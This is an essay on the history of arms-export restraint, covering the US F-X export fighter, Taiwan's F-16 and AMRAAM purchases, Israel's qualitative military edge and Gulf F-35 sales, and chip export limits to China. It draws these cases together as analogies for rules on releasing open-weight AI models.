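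The Soviet Union's reputation as a supplier suffered less than American analysts first expected. In August 1982 the CIA predicted that clients would press for newer weapons and that Jordan might cut back its orders for Soviet anti-aircraft missiles. Jordan instead bought more of the missiles in December 1984, largely because the United States had refused to sell it Stinger missiles. Most clients could not switch suppliers in any case. Cuba and Vietnam had political reasons to keep buying Soviet weapons, and Ethiopia, Mozambique and South Yemen were too poor to buy Western arms.

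### Russia's need for buyers after 1991

Moscow could sell weaker weapons to countries like these because they had no second supplier and lacked the money to attract one. This was already changing in the 1970s, as oil made several Arab clients rich and the Soviet Union came to rely on their payments. A declassified NATO paper estimated that customers would pay for about 70% of the new orders of 1976 in hard currency, which Moscow could spend in the West, and that arms sales brought in perhaps $1.5 billion of it that year. By the mid-1980s, arms sales were bringing in $7 billion to $8 billion a year in hard currency.

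By 1985, according to the CIA, competition from Western suppliers with more sophisticated weapons had led Moscow to provide some of its most advanced systems to selected customers. India, which bought Mirage 2000 fighters from France in 1982, was the only developing country to which Moscow gave the technology to produce advanced Soviet-style weapons. The Indian air force began flying the MiG-29 in 1987, about four years after the Soviet air force did.

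After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia could no longer afford to buy many aircraft from its own factories, which survived on foreign orders. India ordered a new fighter in 1996 and began receiving the full version, the Su-30MKI, in 2002. It had a more advanced radar than the fighters then in Russian service, engines whose nozzles swivelled for tighter turns, and electronics from France, Israel and India. Russia did not order a version for its own air force, the Su-30SM, until 2012, so India had the better aircraft for about ten years.

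StrategyPage (2018) reported that Russia made its guided missiles and satellite-guided bombs mainly for export because its defence budget could not cover large wartime stocks. Egypt, a returning customer, was receiving modern missiles for its new MiG-29M fighters.

China used its purchases to become a producer. It received its first Su-27s in 1992, only about seven years after the fighter entered Soviet service, and in the mid-1990s it bought a licence to assemble 200 more. After building about half of them from Russian kits, it switched to its own version, the J-11B, with Chinese radar and weapons. Russian officials accused China of copying the aircraft, but the licence had already given Chinese engineers the drawings, tools and experience they needed to build their own version.

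Russia's remaining leverage over China was its engines. Chinese factories struggled for years to match them, so China kept buying them. Russia also kept selling complete aircraft, and in 2015 agreed to supply 24 Su-35s, which were more advanced than the Su-27. If Russia had refused, it would have lost a large order, and China would still have had what it learned from the Su-27.

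## American export fighters and missiles held back until a rival had them

The United States disclosed the limits of its export fighter in advance, whereas Iraqi pilots discovered the weaknesses of their Soviet fighters after delivery. In January 1980 the US government published requirements for an export aircraft that had to be less capable than the F-16, the US Air Force's newest fighter. Two companies each built one, but no foreign air force took delivery. Twenty years later the United States sold Taiwan a missile that American pilots also carried, on condition that the missiles stay in America until China had a similar one. Taiwan received its first missiles in 2003.

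### Carter's limits and the exception of 1980

As a candidate in 1976, Jimmy Carter said that the United States could not be both the world's leading champion of peace and its leading arms supplier. In May 1977 he signed a directive to restrain arms sales, which the State Department has published in full as *Presidential Directive/NSC–13*. It barred American companies from selling newly developed advanced weapons abroad until US forces had them in service, and from developing advanced weapons solely for export. It also committed the United States not to be the "first supplier to introduce into a region" a weapon that gave its owner a significantly higher combat capability. Carter exempted the NATO allies, Japan, Australia and New Zealand, promised to honour America's responsibilities to Israel, and kept the power to make other exceptions.

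He used that power often. Annual arms sales rose from $12.8 billion in 1977 to $17.1 billion in 1980, and his spending ceiling covered only slightly more than half of the total, according to Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*. Other suppliers did not join the restraint and took some of the business American companies gave up.

Fighters were the hardest category. For two decades the standard American export fighter had been Northrop's F-5, a light, cheap aircraft that poorer air forces could maintain. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union was exporting the MiG-23 and France was selling advanced Mirages, and the latest version of the F-5, the F-5E, could not match them. The next step up was the F-16, which Carter did not want to sell widely. His ban on export-only weapons also kept anyone from building a fighter in between.

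In early January 1980 he therefore allowed companies to develop an intermediate fighter, called the F-X. *Northrop's F-20 Tigershark* (Bessette, 1986) lists the requirements. The aircraft had to fall between the F-5E and the F-16 in cost and performance. It should defend its owner's airspace well, but its range and bomb load had to be too small to compete with advanced fighters in attacking ground targets. It also had to be hard for buyers to upgrade without American approval. The government would not pay for its development or guarantee any sales.

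Officials expected the F-X to reduce demand for the F-16. According to Corbett's *Dilemmas and Decisions in US Security Assistance Policy*, a study by several government departments had found that more countries would ask for first-line fighters without an intermediate choice. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency objected that too few countries would buy advanced fighters to justify the exception. Carter soon weakened the policy. On 12 January, about a week after announcing it, he approved F-16s for Egypt in principle, according to Brzezinski's (1980) *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)* to the secretaries of state and defence. Egypt could also have the F-X if it was built.

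### Two ways to build a lesser fighter

General Dynamics, the F-16's maker, replaced the aircraft's modern engine with an older one, the J79. The resulting F-16/79 had 18,000 pounds of thrust instead of 25,000, with less range and less agility at low altitude. Because so little else changed, the aircraft was flying by October 1980, and estimates of its development cost range from $20 million to $60 million.

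Northrop developed the F-5G from the F-5E by replacing its two small engines with a single new one that gave 60% more thrust. Northrop's chief executive, Thomas Jones, had asked in a one-page memo for 80% of the F-16's capability at half the cost, according to *A Case Study of the F-20 Tigershark* (Martin and Schmidt, 1987). The company expected air forces to retire about 4,000 light fighters and hoped to supply up to 1,500 of the replacements.

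The forecast had some basis, since more than 2,300 F-5s had gone abroad even though the F-5 was also less capable than the best American fighters. But many early customers had received theirs free as military aid, and no official document had called the F-5 second-rate. To exempt the F-X from Carter's own ban, his government had to explain publicly why some countries should have a lesser aircraft. In Bessette's view, this stigmatised the F-X from the start.

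General Dynamics had a similar problem with the F-16/79. The trade magazine Australian Aviation's *Update* pointed out that any country that bought it would have to ask why it had settled for a "detuned" F-16 when others had the real one. Hans Mark, a former Air Force secretary, said the F-16/79 would not sell well because countries disliked buying aircraft with degraded performance.

### Pakistan and others hold out for the F-16

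On 8 July 1981 Ronald Reagan replaced Carter's directive with one that treated arms sales as a normal way to strengthen friendly countries (Reagan Library, 1981). Reagan dropped the ban on export-only weapons and the rule against being first to bring an advanced weapon into a region. He kept the F-X policy, however, so any F-16 sale outside the old exemptions still counted as an exception. That year his administration approved F-16s for South Korea, Pakistan and Venezuela, all potential F-X customers.

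The Carter administration had offered Pakistan A-7 attack aircraft and F-5s, according to an interview in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. General Zia ul-Haq's military government answered that such planes were not good enough to justify the risks of accepting American aid. Zia's bargaining position improved after Soviet troops entered neighbouring Afghanistan in December 1979, because Washington then needed his help. Reagan's officials also offered the F-5G, but nobody had yet built or tested one, and Pakistan wanted aircraft immediately.

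Pakistan got 40 F-16s for $1.1 billion, alongside a six-year package of military and economic aid worth $3.2 billion. Congress let its deadline for blocking the sale pass in November 1981, as reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US jet sale to Pakistan slides in past deadline* (1981). The Pentagon had said delivery would take two and a half years. Under pressure from the State Department, it found six aircraft within a year by diverting planes meant for Europe.

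Pakistan then refused to accept the jets because the first six lacked the best American equipment for warning a pilot of enemy radar (Gwertzman, 1982, *Pakistan Balking at Jet Purchase*). Unlike Iraq with its MiG-23s, Pakistan found the shortcoming before delivery, and its supplier badly needed its cooperation. American intelligence officials feared that Pakistan would pass the equipment to China, but Secretary of State George Shultz thought that refusing to supply it would make Pakistan less willing to listen to American concerns about its nuclear programme (Wilson Center, *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*).

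The National Intelligence Council's *Pakistan* (1982), a memo to the CIA's deputy head dated 19 November, warned that losing the sale would remove any basis for talks with Zia on that programme. Pakistan, the buyer, was the one threatening to stop the sale by refusing the aircraft, and American officials worried about losing their influence. The two governments announced a settlement the day before Zia arrived in Washington in December. Pakistan flew its F-16s for years before the United States stopped further deliveries in 1990.

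Other buyers also turned down the export fighters. Venezuela tested the F-16/79 and asked for the F-16 instead. Jordan rejected the F-5G in April 1982. *The Export Fighter Program* (Kelly, 1986) quotes an official at Jordan's embassy as saying, "We have to look for quality rather than quantity." Jordan also feared that accepting the F-5G would hurt its chances of getting F-16s later. In August an American team flew to Peru to offer 26 F-16/79s, but the head of the Peruvian air force cancelled the meeting when he learned that they were not full F-16s. Peru later bought Mirage 2000s from France.

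Singapore came closest to buying the F-16/79. It ordered a small number, but after the administration agreed to let Thailand buy the F-16, Singapore insisted on the same treatment and switched its order to that plane.

American officials offered to sell advanced fighters to the smaller Gulf states of Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates once they had bought the F-X and learned to operate it. The three states were unwilling to buy the F-X first. That would have meant paying for two new fleets, when France would sell them an advanced fighter straight away.

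By March 1984 the government had sold no F-Xs, while countries had bought more than 1,100 fighters of other types since the policy began. The administration had refused six countries' requests for advanced fighters and offered them the F-X instead, but later cleared four of them for the F-16. Richard Armitage, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that his department could discourage sales of advanced aircraft, but "we cannot force these countries to buy the F-X."

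### How Northrop lost $1.2 billion

Once the F-16 was on sale, an aircraft with 80% of its capability was hard to sell. Northrop therefore improved the F-5G until it could compete directly with the F-16, adding a new radar, a modern cockpit and computer, more fuel and a more powerful version of the engine. The first aircraft flew in August 1982, and in November the Air Force let Northrop rename the F-5G the F-20 to distinguish it from the old F-5.

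The improvements led General Dynamics to complain that the F-20 was now too good to qualify as an F-X. With them, the plane was also no longer especially cheap. Northrop had first planned to charge about $1 million more than for an F-5E, and Jones had aimed for half the F-16's cost. In April 1985 Northrop offered the US Air Force 396 F-20s at $15 million each, including support, when General Dynamics was charging $18 million for its latest F-16. Two months later General Dynamics offered a stripped-down F-16 for $13.5 million.

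Northrop made the offer because foreign buyers kept asking why the US Air Force did not fly the F-20 itself. Jones had complained in 1984 that no sovereign nation would welcome an aircraft that the US government labelled "intermediate". Officials had tried to help by promoting the F-X abroad. They also once proposed buying 20 for stock, but a congressional committee blocked the purchase because neither F-X aircraft was in production.

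The F-20 may have been an excellent aircraft. Northrop claimed that it broke down less often than the F-16 and could take off sooner in an emergency. Martin and Schmidt doubt the comparison because Northrop's figures came from about 1,500 carefully prepared test flights, while the F-16's came from years of ordinary service. Two of the three F-20s crashed during demonstrations or practice for them, killing both pilots. Investigators found no fault in the aircraft, but the accidents made it look risky.

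On 31 October 1986 the Air Force decided to convert 270 of its older F-16s for air defence instead of buying either company's new fighter. Northrop cancelled the F-20 soon afterward. It and its subcontractors had spent about $1.2 billion on the plane, which Martin and Schmidt called the largest private investment ever made in the defence industry.

They blame the failure mainly on the 1981 policy change, and think Northrop might have found customers if Carter's restraint had lasted. That is plausible for countries that relied on American credit. But Carter had already approved F-16s for South Korea and Egypt, Pakistan had rejected lesser aircraft while he was still in office, and Peru could turn to France. A longer ban would have given Northrop more time to find buyers, but it would also have sent more of them to French companies.

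### Taiwan's refusal, its own fighter and the sale of 1992

Taiwan was one of the countries that wanted the export fighter but was not allowed to buy it. It hoped to buy about 150, nearly enough to start production. Carter had vetoed a sale in October 1978, two months before he announced diplomatic relations with Beijing. When Reagan took office, Northrop expected him to reverse the decision, because he had spoken warmly of Taiwan during the campaign. But Reagan also wanted China's help against the Soviet Union.

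On 11 January 1982 the State Department refused again, saying that "no military need for such aircraft exists" (quoted in Fisher 2018, *Reassessing the Decision to Withhold Sale of the F-20 Fighter to Taiwan*). It offered to let Taiwan keep building F-5Es under licence. In August the United States and China issued a joint communiqué in which the United States said it would not raise the quality or quantity of its arms sales to Taiwan above the level of recent years. Kan (2013), in *Taiwan*, lists the communiqué among the main elements of American policy on the island.

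So Taiwan designed its own fighter, the Ching-kuo. Its F-5E factory already had trained workers, and Washington let American companies sell Taiwan the expertise it lacked. General Dynamics helped design the airframe, and Garrett worked on the engine. The radar drew on the one General Electric had developed for the F-20. Beijing could object less easily to a Taiwanese aircraft designed with American help than to an American one.

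The Ching-kuo first flew in May 1989 and reached operational squadrons in the mid-1990s, more than a decade after the refusal. Its small engines limited its range and payload, and it was not as good as the best foreign fighters. Taiwan had planned to build about 250. Once it could buy better aircraft abroad, it cut the number to 130, but it kept the engineers and the factory. The manufacturer later developed an advanced training aircraft from the design, and a Taiwanese military institute developed a radar-guided missile, the Sky Sword II, for the Ching-kuo.

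American restraint ended after China bought Russian fighters. The first Su-27s arrived in 1992 and were better than any fighter Taiwan had. On 2 September that year, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would sell Taiwan 150 F-16s for about $6 billion. His administration argued that the sale was consistent with the 1982 communiqué because Taiwan needed to replace ageing aircraft and China had changed the military balance.

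The Su-27 gave Bush a good reason to sell, but he had others. He announced the sale at the General Dynamics factory in Fort Worth, Texas, two months before an election, when the company was cutting thousands of jobs there. France was also negotiating with Taiwan and sold it 60 Mirage 2000-5s that November. Because all these reasons favored a sale, nobody can tell whether the Su-27 alone would have been enough. In 1982, Washington had not publicly promised to reconsider if China bought such an aircraft.

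Taiwan received F-16A and F-16B models, although the US Air Force had been buying the later F-16C since the mid-1980s. The first arrived in 1997, when China had been flying the Su-27 for about five years. Waiting until China had the Su-27 therefore left Taiwan at a disadvantage while its F-16s were built and delivered.

### A missile sold but kept in America

The AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered US service in 1991, carries its own small radar. It uses this radar to find the target in the last part of its flight, so the pilot who fired it can turn away. With the older Sparrow missile, the pilot had to keep flying toward the enemy, with the aircraft's radar pointed at the target, until the missile hit. In a long-range fight between similar aircraft, the side with AMRAAMs therefore has a considerable advantage.

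Reagan dropped Carter's rule against being first to introduce a new capability into a region, but later administrations applied the same idea to the AMRAAM. They did not want to start a race for such missiles among countries that did not yet have them, or to leave friendly countries without the AMRAAM if a rival bought the Russian equivalent, the R-77.

In April 2000 the Clinton administration agreed to sell Taiwan the missile, and in September it notified Congress of a sale of up to 200, worth about $150 million. The United States would store the missiles on its own territory and deliver them if China acquired a similar missile or threatened to attack. In the meantime, Taiwan could pay for the weapons, adapt its F-16s and prepare its pilots.

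The American government both wrote the condition and judged whether China had met it. The condition was ambiguous, because acquiring a missile could mean signing a contract, receiving the first shipment or having a pilot who could fire one. In mid-2002 American newspapers reported that Chinese Su-30 fighters had test-fired R-77s. This was about as clear as such evidence gets, and the Bush administration decided to deliver Taiwan's missiles. The first arrived in 2003. The manufacturer was still filling the order when China carried out its tests, so the storage requirement seems to have delayed delivery very little.

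| Weapon | Enters US service | US approves sale to Taiwan | China has an equivalent | First delivery to Taiwan | Years behind US service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 1979 | 1992 | 1992 (Su-27) | 1997 | 18 |
| AMRAAM | 1991 | 2000 | 2002 (R-77) | 2003 | 12 |

Thailand and Singapore faced much the same condition, except that it depended on what their neighbours acquired rather than what China did. Thailand ordered eight F/A-18 fighters in 1996 and wanted AMRAAMs for them. Washington agreed to sell the missiles but reportedly meant to keep them in the United States unless another country in the region obtained something comparable. Thailand cancelled the aircraft in 1998 during the Asian financial crisis. Singapore's purchase of 100 AMRAAMs in 2000 came with a similar restriction. A purchase by any one friendly government in Southeast Asia might therefore release missiles to the others.

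The restraint probably did not keep such missiles out of the region for long. Taiwan's Mirages came with the French MICA, which also has its own radar, and deliveries began in 1997. Taiwan's own Sky Sword II has its own radar too, so Taiwan already had two missiles of this type when Washington agreed in 2000 not to be first. The delay still kept a third, very capable missile out of Taiwanese hands, and it gave Beijing less reason to accuse the United States of starting a race. But the actual lag in the Taiwan Strait depended on France and on Taiwan's engineers.

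### Which release rules these sales resemble

The F-X most resembles a model that a company deliberately makes weaker than its best, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Among the release rules, the one-generation rule is most like the F-X, because it also keeps users a step behind the supplier. But under that rule users eventually get a product that was once the supplier's best, whereas an F-X would always have been inferior to the supplier's best fighters.

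General Dynamics in effect proposed a one-generation rule in the 1980s. When the F-16C arrived, the company argued that the F-16A was no longer a first-line fighter and should count as an F-X. The administration declined to reclassify it, yet Taiwan was glad to buy 150 of the older models in 1992. Buyers cared strongly about whether the US Air Force had flown an aircraft itself, which suggests that an old flagship may win more trust abroad than a new model built to be weaker.

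The comparison exaggerates how badly a weaker AI model would do. An air force keeps a fighter for decades and may have to send it against a better one, while a software developer can replace a model within days and often needs only one that is cheap and good enough. Open weights also give users privacy and independence that a stronger hosted model cannot. The F-20 had no comparable advantage over the F-16, because customers could own either aircraft outright, though it was somewhat cheaper and perhaps easier to maintain. The comparison holds best for foreign competition. A government that holds its companies' open models below the level of foreign ones can expect users to choose the foreign models, as Peru chose French fighters.

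The AMRAAM sale followed a ceiling rule, like the one the White House considered for open models in July 2026. Taiwan received a first-rate weapon, which the United States released in response to a rival's progress. Taiwan accepted the delay because it knew what it would get and what had to happen first. No F-X customer outside the Gulf was ever offered that assurance.

The rule is harder to apply to AI for three reasons. Published weights would be available to China too, whereas missiles delivered to Taiwan armed only Taiwan. Observers can detect a missile test, but evaluators can disagree by months about when one model matched another. And because the AMRAAM was still an excellent missile twelve years after it entered American service, officials had to judge the level of China's missiles only once, while for AI they would have to make that judgment every couple of months.

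The United States could respond quickly because it had the missiles on order before China tested its own. An AI developer could copy this part of the arrangement by finishing the safety tests on a model, keeping the weights ready and publishing them on the day a rival's model reached the same level. Even then, its model would come out second. Taiwan's air force had 60 French fighters on order within three months of Bush's announcement because France had not waited for a rival to act first.

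## Israel's guaranteed military edge over its neighbours

The United States armed one side in the Taiwan Strait and watched what Russia sold to the other, but in the Middle East it arms both Israel and Arab states that have been Israel's enemies. Since 2008, a law has required it to preserve Israel's military edge. Israel has kept that edge since the 1970s, although American sales have also greatly improved the Arab air forces.

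### What the law requires

Officials call the commitment Israel's "qualitative military edge". Israel has much less land and far fewer people than its potential enemies, so it needs better equipment and training to compensate. The Washington Institute, a think tank, describes the commitment as a tradition of every president since Lyndon Johnson, who left office in 1969.

Congress wrote Israel's military edge into law in the *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008*. The Act defines the edge as the ability to defeat "any credible conventional military threat" from a state, a coalition or an armed group while suffering minimal damage and casualties, using superior weapons, intelligence and communications. The president must assess the edge continually and report on it every four years. When the government notifies Congress of a major arms sale to any other country in the Middle East, it must certify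 that the sale will not harm Israel's edge.

The test covers Israel's forces as a whole, so a neighbour may own a better aircraft of one type as long as Israel would still win a war. The US government can also approve a sale and restore the edge by giving Israel something else. The administration that wants to make the sale also decides whether it passes the test. No outside body checks that decision, and the administration can classify its reasoning.

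*Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales*, a Congressional Research Service report (Sharp, Zanotti and colleagues, 2020), describes several ways the US government protected Israel's edge long before 2008. The government usually sold new technology to Israel first, and gave Israel a better version or let it modify its own. It also put conditions on what Arab buyers could do with their weapons, and compensated Israel for large sales to them.

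### The limits on Saudi Arabia's F-15s

Israel received the F-15, then the best American fighter, in 1976. Saudi Arabia asked for 60 the next year. President Carter tied that sale to sales of 15 more F-15s and 75 F-16s to Israel and 50 of the older F-5Es to Egypt, and said he would withdraw all three sales if Congress rejected any of them.

To win votes, his defence secretary promised that the Saudi aircraft would not have extra fuel tanks that fit closely against the body or racks for carrying several bombs. Saudi Arabia also agreed not to base the fighters at Tabuk, its air base nearest Israel. Two months later, the Saudi defence minister asked for a commitment to let the aircraft carry more bombs, but American officials refused.

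The ban on the fuel tanks lasted about three years. In 1981 President Reagan proposed selling Saudi Arabia more than 100 sets, along with five AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar and can direct fighters from far behind the front. The House voted heavily against the package, but the Senate let it through by 52 votes to 48 after Saudi Arabia agreed to share all the intelligence the AWACS gathered and to fly them only for defence and within its own borders, unless the United States consented otherwise.

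These conditions had some force because the aircraft needed American help to fly. Richard Armitage of the Pentagon told Congress in 1986 that if Saudi Arabia broke them, the United States would stop maintenance and training and "bring the AWACS program rapidly to a halt". Israel got little in return for this sale. It signed a strategic cooperation agreement with the United States a month after the Senate vote, but Washington suspended it within weeks, when Israel extended its law to the Golan Heights.

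Congress also limited Saudi Arabia to 60 F-15s at a time, under a 1987 agreement that became law the next year. Saudi Arabia bought 12 more to replace any lost in accidents, and paid the United States to store those above the limit, much as Taiwan's missiles were later kept in America. The law also barred it from getting the F-15E, a version built for attacking ground targets. In August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President Bush waived the 60-aircraft limit and sold Saudi Arabia 24 more F-15s.

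Some limits distinguished between models of the same weapon. In 1988 Kuwait asked for 300 Maverick missiles, 200 of a model for use against ground targets and 100 of a model for ships and other large targets. After objections in Congress, it got 300 of the second model.

In September 1992, Bush announced the sale of 72 more F-15s to Saudi Arabia. This version, the F-15S, could attack ground targets, but less well than the F-15E. Israel received Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, and the United States stored equipment in Israel that Israeli forces could use with its approval. Israel then ordered the F-15I, a better attack version than the F-15S, but the first arrived in 1998, about three years after Saudi Arabia received its first F-15S.

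The older promises also weakened over time. Saudi Arabia moved F-15s to Tabuk in 2003, during the American invasion of Iraq, and kept them there despite Israeli complaints. In 2010 the Obama administration agreed to sell the kingdom the F-15SA, one of the most advanced versions of the aircraft, and to upgrade its existing F-15s. Sharp and colleagues observe that many Middle Eastern buyers who first received aircraft with limited capabilities later got the missing ones.

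### An Emirati F-16 better than the American one

In 2000 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) ordered 80 F-16s in a new version, the Block 60, and paid about $3 billion toward developing it. Its radar steers the beam electronically instead of by moving a dish, which lets it follow many targets at once. The UAE received its first Block 60s in 2005, but the US Air Force didn't begin fitting such radars to its own F-16s until around 2020. Yuval Steinitz, an Israeli minister, acknowledged in 2020 that the Emirati F-16s were also more advanced than Israel's.

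The United States could sell the UAE a better F-16 than its own without giving up its lead, because the F-16 was no longer its best fighter. The F-22, a stealth aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, entered American service in December 2005, the same year Block 60 deliveries began, and Congress had barred its export even to Israel. The UAE therefore had the best version of an older generation of fighter. Nobody had deliberately made it worse, and Emirati pilots had no reason to feel cheated the way Iraqi pilots had with the MiG-23.

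Israel usually received something for each large sale to an Arab state:

| Year | Sale to an Arab state | Compensation for Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 60 F-15s for Saudi Arabia | 15 F-15s and 75 F-16s |
| 1992 | 72 F-15s for Saudi Arabia | Helicopters and stored American equipment |
| 2007 | 900 kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones, for Saudi Arabia | A more advanced version of the kits |
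| 2010 | 84 F-15SAs for Saudi Arabia | 20 more F-35s |
| 2013 | Advanced F-16s for the UAE | Refuelling aircraft, radar, missiles that attack radars, and an offer of V-22 transport aircraft |

Israel later dropped the V-22 purchase for lack of money, so the table lists weapons Washington offered, not all of which were delivered. But the pattern kept Israel ahead while raising the level of weaponry on both sides. A relative guarantee protects the favoured recipient without limiting how dangerous the region's weapons become.

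### The F-35 in the Gulf

The F-35 is a newer stealth fighter, and Israel received its first in 2016. The UAE had been asking for the plane since about 2014, and a sale became possible in August 2020, when it agreed to normal relations with Israel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly opposed the sale at first, but in October he and his defence minister said they would not object, after the American defence secretary had promised to preserve Israel's edge.

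The State Department then approved the sale of up to 50 F-35s for an estimated $10.4 billion, according to DefenceTalk. The Wilson Center noted that Israel had first been due to receive the same number. The two governments completed their letters of agreement in January 2021, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE and the F-35*, and the new Biden administration confirmed in April that the sale would go ahead.

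The United States has not sold F-35 fighters to the UAE. American officials feared that China could learn the aircraft's secrets through its ties with the UAE, including Chinese equipment in the UAE's telephone networks. The UAE suspended the talks in December 2021, objecting to the conditions Washington wanted, and ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France the same month.

Saudi Arabia asked to buy as many as 48 F-35s in 2025, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Saudi Arabia’s request to buy F-35 jets clears key Pentagon hurdle* (2025). President Trump announced on 17 November that he would sell them. Israel asked him to make the sale conditional on Saudi Arabia normalising relations with Israel, but did not oppose it outright, according to Axios' *U.S. will sell Saudi Arabia advanced F-35 fighter jets, Trump says* (2025). The Israeli air force, however, sent political leaders a paper objecting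 to the sale.

American officials told Reuters that the Saudi aircraft could be less capable than Israel's but did not say how, according to The EurAsian Times. Shortening their range would protect Israel less than it would have with Emirati jets, because the Saudi city of Tabuk is close to Israel. The UAE is about 1,150 nautical miles away, roughly twice the distance an F-35 can fly out and still return without refuelling. Limits on the sensors, electronics or weapons would matter more.

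Washington may not need to weaken the aircraft, because an unmodified F-35 is already inferior to Israel's version in some ways. Israel has permission to add its own jamming equipment and missiles, and its aircraft can operate without the manufacturer's computer network for maintenance and spare parts, which other foreign customers depend on. Even Israel cannot alter the aircraft's main software, so American staff must write the code that connects Israeli equipment to it.

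On 17 September 2026, the State Department approved the sale of 48 F-35s, 49 engines and support to Saudi Arabia for $24.3 billion, without an agreement between Saudi Arabia and Israel. The department wrote in its notice that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region", as Ynet's *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026) reported. The day before the approval, the New York Times reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency doubted whether Saudi Arabia could keep Chinese spies away from the aircraft.

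The sale still had to pass a review by Congress, and *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* (Morganbesser, 2026) predicted opposition there. By early December, no signed contract had been made public and no Gulf state had received an F-35. A source told the Israeli news site Walla that Saudi Arabia would receive its first aircraft about five years after signing, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal*. If so, Israel will have flown the F-35 for about 15 years before any Gulf state does. Its lead was six years over Saudi Arabia with the F-15 and three years over Egypt with the F-16.

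### Why the gap has lasted

Israel had already been ahead for three decades when the 2008 law passed, so the law cannot be the main reason for its edge. Before then, the pressure came from members of Congress who examined each arms sale for its effect on Israel. Congress has never blocked a sale by formal vote, and since 1983 doing so has required a two-thirds majority in both houses if the president vetoes the attempt. But members' opposition changed or ended many sales. In 1985 it stopped a sale to Jordan of 40 F-20s or F-16s, which might have given Northrop its first customer for the F-20. The 2008 law turned this pressure into a routine that every administration must follow.

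American grants also help Israel pay for its weapons, while most countries promised first access to a weapon still have to find a way to pay for it. Under a 2016 agreement, the United States pledged $33 billion in weapons grants over ten years, and Israel bought its first 50 F-35s with American grants.

Israel also watches proposed sales closely. It has its own engineers and intelligence, regularly discusses the sales with American officials, and has allies in Congress who will raise its objections. The people a delayed AI release is meant to protect, such as hospital managers and power grid operators, have no comparable way to inspect each model and ask for more time.

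Some of Israel's advantage has little to do with American rules. An Israeli defence official told Walla that the advantage lay "not just in the machine, but mainly in the people". Sargent, writing for the London School of Economics, notes that F-15s and F-16s did not enable Egypt or Saudi Arabia to overcome Israeli dominance, which suggests that pilots, planning and Israel's own electronics matter a good deal. Israel also has unacknowledged nuclear weapons, and the Washington Institute argues that Israel relies on them more as its neighbours' conventional forces improve.

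### What it cost, and where Gulf buyers went instead

Compensating Israel makes each arms sale to its neighbours more expensive for Washington. After the Saudi sale was approved in 2026, Israeli officials planned to ask for a role in developing classified systems and for weapons the United States had so far refused to sell them, including munitions for destroying deeply buried targets. Israel was already struggling to pay for more F-15s and F-35s, so the United States may have to cover some of the cost with new grants.

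The limits also led buyers to order from other countries. With Congress opposed to more F-15s, Saudi Arabia signed a large deal for British Tornados in 1985 and agreed to buy more in 1988. The Tornado was designed to attack ground targets, a capability the United States had tried to keep off Saudi F-15s. Saudi Arabia also secretly bought Chinese ballistic missiles that could reach all of Israel, and American officials discovered the purchase in 1988. Today it has 72 European Typhoon fighters alongside its F-15s, according to The Aviationist's *Trump Says F-35 Sale to Saudi Arabia Has Been Approved* (2026). The UAE and Saudi Arabia both bought armed drones from China when the United States would not sell them American ones.

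For several kinds of weapon, the least cautious supplier determined how advanced a weapon Israel's neighbours could buy, much as the least cautious developer determines how capable open models are. Israel's edge survived partly because no other country was selling a stealth fighter as good as the F-35.

Most Middle Eastern buyers nevertheless added new suppliers without leaving the old one. Between 2000 and 2019, the United States supplied nearly 45% of the region's arms imports, Russia 19% and China about 2.5%. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales in the Middle East* finds that some of these states seem to be relying more on the United States for protection while looking for other suppliers and building their own arms industries. Buying French or Chinese weapons did not bring American troops and bases. This dependence may not have changed the buyers' policies, and members of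 Congress often complained that it had not.

Buying from China can improve a Gulf state's bargaining position, but it can also prevent the state from getting the best American equipment. China's presence in the Emirates has kept the UAE from getting the F-35 for more than five years. Similar worries about Saudi Arabia did not prevent approval, though Congress and American security officials can still make delivery conditional on removing Chinese equipment.

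## Weaker chips and weaker encryption sold abroad

For years, American officials let companies sell China chipmaking machines as long as the machines were somewhat out of date. China narrowed the gap in chipmaking with machines from several countries. From 2022, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, sold China versions it had weakened to satisfy export rules. In 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government turned away many of the AI chips Washington was willing to sell. American companies also had to weaken the encryption in software they sold abroad in the 1990s, and that encryption was still putting Americans at risk 15 years after the US government relaxed the rules.

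### Two generations behind in chipmaking

Around 2000, American export officials aimed to keep China's chip factories at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the best commercial ones. No regulation mentioned this aim, but two senior officials described it in 2001 to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined whether the effort was working. The Departments of Commerce, Defense and State reviewed a draft and denied having such a policy, though Commerce's detailed comments acknowledged that it limited certain exports to technology two generations behind.

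GAO measured the gap by feature size, the size of the components on a chip, in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). When components are smaller, more fit on each chip, and each step down in size, such as from 0.35 to 0.25 microns, counts as a new generation. The investigators toured factories in China and spoke to more than 170 people in industry, universities and governments.

| Year | China (microns) | United States (microns) | China's size divided by America's |
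|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 5 | 1 | 5.0 |
| 1994 | 3 | 0.35 | 8.6 |
| 1997 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| 1999 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1.9 |
| 2001 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 1.4 |

GAO estimated that China was 7 to 10 years behind in 1986 and two years behind or less by 2002. Almost all of the catching up came after 1994, as the last column shows. Foreign companies were building factories in China at the time. Of the eight newest large factories, five were joint ventures with companies such as Philips and NEC, and foreign investors alone had paid for the other three. The Defense Department doubted that China had come so far, but it relied partly on a study using 1997 data, while GAO had collected its figures from the factories in 2001.

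China's most advanced chipmaking then stayed about one generation behind. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) found that China's leading chipmaker was producing 65-nanometre features when American companies had reached 45. But only about 7% of the chips made in China came that close to the frontier, and most were four to seven generations old, so the country still lacked good chips in quantity.

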